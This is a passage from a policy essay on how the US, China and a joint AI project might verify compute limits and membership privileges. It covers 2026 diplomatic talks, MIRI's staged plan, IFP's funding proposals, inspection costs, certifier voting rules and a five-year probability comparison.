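The argument for an interim deal is stronger for limits than for privileges. If a three-month limit on training fails, the honest side loses up to three months of progress. If a joint project hands over model weights and the checks fail, it permanently loses control of them. The interim approach therefore suits privileges that the project can withdraw quickly. The crash program might also never happen, because a first deal can relieve the pressure for a second, as the Partial Test Ban relieved the pressure for a complete ban after 1963.

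The US government is skeptical of agreements that would slow it down at all. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19. In September, he had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reasoning is that limits hurt the leader more than its rivals, and weak verification makes the deal worse. But the administration has agreed to narrower commitments with China.

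### Talks and statements in 2026

According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. IFP points out that the statement gives little justification for its claims and is vague enough to cover many policies. The signatures show that many people inside the companies want the tools, but not that they agree on when to use them.

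Soon afterward, the US and China held the first AI dialogue of their trade talks during the September round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

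Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

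The clearest result of the summit was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) but announced nothing about verification. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

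Researchers have gone further than the governments. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on how the US and China might verify AI commitments. It discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and groups possible methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. It does not recommend a particular arrangement, because the methods differ in maturity and need more testing and more contact with governments and industry.

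### MIRI's six stages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes an appendix on stages by which the US and China could build up to MIRI's proposed halt. It presents these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments do | What happens to verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First steps | The US and China renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | They track chips, make limited declarations and begin research |
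| 2. Communication | Senior officials set up secure channels; the two countries announce very large training runs in advance; states begin pooling resources | They exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centers; researchers build prototypes |
| 3. Commitments | The US and China lead talks on a training ban and other limits | They test ways to verify how chips are used |
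| 4. Agreement | The limits take effect | Inspectors and other checks enforce them |
| 5. Preparation | Countries work on making superintelligence safe | Governments adapt the agreement as technology and politics change |
| 6. Superintelligence | Countries put the solutions into practice | Safety and coordination systems continue |

The US and China are somewhere in the first two stages. They have a commitment on military AI and an agreed incident channel, but have not announced any exchange of chip declarations.

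The plan has no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so in its present form it couldn't protect an applicant from delay. But it could start without new chips. Inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to AI chips, while engineers worked on security features that could later make some visits unnecessary. The drawback is very intrusive supervision, since any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

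The MIRI Technical Governance Team also treats supervised computing as a reason to join. Countries that accepted the rules would get access to the coalition's clusters for beneficial work.

### How IFP would speed up the tools

IFP's recommendations are meant to raise the yearly chance of success. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. It wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would decide what its tools need to verify and by when, then fund work toward those goals.

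Hardware is a major bottleneck because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP suggests that AI companies lend or donate equipment for shared test sites where researchers can take devices apart and try to break them. Companies would then help build a complete data center to show that the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost.

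For well-defined problems, IFP recommends prizes that pay only for success. It cites a contest that awarded more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs and improved average speed by 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. Under its plan, two US science agencies would fund longer-term research, and intelligence agencies would prepare to look for hidden data centers and to support an early agreement.

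IFP also wants to use the dialogue with China to discuss which tools each country would accept and whether the two would audit each other or invite a third party. National AI institutes elsewhere would help develop common methods. IFP acknowledges in a footnote that US government involvement might make other countries trust the technology less, but it considers speed more important than international support at the start. A joint project would have to give that support more weight, since a tool can't open privileges to an applicant that refuses to install it.

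### Remedies and what they cost

A default that takes effect if the founders miss a deadline gives them a reason to finish on time. The default can be more limited than the privilege the member applied for. If a member is waiting to run a large cluster at home and nobody has made a finding by the deadline, the project could be required to provide similar computing power at one of its own sites. The member would get most of the benefit, and the project wouldn't have to rely on an unfinished tool. For a full copy of model weights, a safe default might be only a public explanation and a new deadline, because the release can't be reversed.

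Both sides could exploit the deadline. An applicant that expected to fail the tests might refuse them and wait for the deadline to pass, so the clock should stop whenever the applicant blocks testing. Founders might issue a hasty negative finding to prevent the default from taking effect, so the rules should require any negative finding to identify the tests that the tool failed. As the Iran deal shows, careful drafting can't stop governments from accusing the other side of a breach and refusing to act.

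Provisional access avoids some of the waiting. The project can give an applicant an account or computing time for a year, and renew it if the checks go well. This carries a risk for the applicant, whose hospitals and companies might come to depend on a service that the project could stop. It also carries a risk for the founders, because cutting off a paying member may become politically difficult after several renewals. Automatic expiry would help, because access would end unless the project decided to renew it.

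An applicant could also accept more intrusive inspection in place of missing technology. Suppose a site needs four inspectors at all times. Covering shifts and leave would take about 20 people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, less than 1% of the price of 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The larger drawback is the loss of secrecy, since inspectors who work inside a data center learn a good deal about its owner. Small states with little military computing may find this acceptable, but a major power may not. The project would need to offer the arrangement as a choice, or inspectors meant to be temporary could become a permanent condition of membership for weaker countries.

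Joint funding can shorten the technical delay. If more money and more test sites raised the yearly chance of success from 25% to 40%, the average wait would fall from four years to two and a half, and the chance of waiting more than eight years would fall from 10% to under 2%. An applicant that helped test a tool would also have more reason to trust it. However, its engineers would learn the tool's weaknesses, and a government might keep its best attack secret for later use. Prizes for reporting flaws would encourage companies and universities to disclose them, but are unlikely to exceed what a secret flaw is worth to an intelligence agency.

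An independent certifier could judge whether a technology works, instead of governments with a stake in the answer. Whether the certifier needs experts chosen by applicants depends on how its other experts behave. In an extreme case, a panel has three neutral experts, who each judge correctly 80% of the time, and two experts appointed by the founders, who always vote no. A majority would then require all three neutral experts to vote yes, so the panel would approve a working tool only 51% of the time and a bad tool less than 1% of the time.

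If two experts from applicants join the panel and always vote yes, a simple majority of the seven approves a working tool 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Requiring five votes out of seven returns those figures to 51% and just under 1%. A project could use the simple majority for access it can withdraw and the stricter rule for chips on a member's soil. Real experts are less predictable than this. Applicants' experts could also explain the tests to their own governments.

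The certifier's independence would need protection. If the founders paid for it each year, they could threaten to cut its budget, and if applicants paid fees, it might favor approval. Long-term funding from all members would reduce both pressures. The certifier would still need access to companies' secrets, which the companies might refuse to give.

### One applicant over five years

A mid-sized country might apply to a joint project with nine founders because it wants to use the project's models, install some chips and eventually run a cluster of 100,000 H100s at home. The project would need better monitoring only for the large cluster.

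Under a strict condition, all membership privileges open at the same time, once the monitoring is ready and all nine founders agree. The monitoring has a 25% chance of becoming ready each year. Once it is ready, the founders vote once a year until the vote is unanimous, and each founder has a 90% chance of approving.

The alternative combines the remedies. The country gets revocable access immediately and may install up to 20,000 H100s during the first year, with inspectors always on site. Joint funding raises the monitoring technology's chance of becoming ready each year to 40%. The seven-member panel judges its readiness each year and needs five votes to approve it. The founders can overturn an approval only by a two-thirds vote. If the panel has not approved the technology after three years, the country automatically gets equivalent computing time at a project site.

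| Time | Strict condition | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nothing | Use of models and computing time at a project site |
| During year 1 | Nothing, unless the whole package opens | Up to 20,000 H100s at home, with constant inspection |
| End of year 1 | 10% chance that the package has opened | 20% chance that the large cluster has correctly opened |
| End of year 3 | 36% chance | 61% chance; otherwise, equivalent computing time at a project site |
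| End of year 5 | 59% chance | 83% chance |

The combination also creates about a 1% chance over five years that the panel approves monitoring that doesn't work. If founders deciding unanimously would almost never make that mistake, the strict condition is slightly safer on this point. But that condition also leaves the applicant with a 41% chance of having received nothing after five years.

The better funding and the certifier both contribute to the higher chance. The large cluster would have a 66% chance of opening by the end of year five with the certifier alone, and a 76% chance with the funding alone and a unanimous vote of the founders. These calculations assume that experts and governments can change their minds each year. If they all stuck to their first opinions, the chance would be about 47% with both remedies and 30% under the strict condition.

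Early access still carries a risk. Suppose inspectors discover in the second year that 2,000 of the country's chips are missing. The project can close the country's accounts and stop further deliveries, but it may not get the chips back. At today's efficiency, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 40 years on the missing chips. If efficiency rose tenfold in a year, training an equally capable model would take four years, and after another such year it would take about five months. The cap on chips at home therefore has to fall over time, even for a member that has kept every promise.
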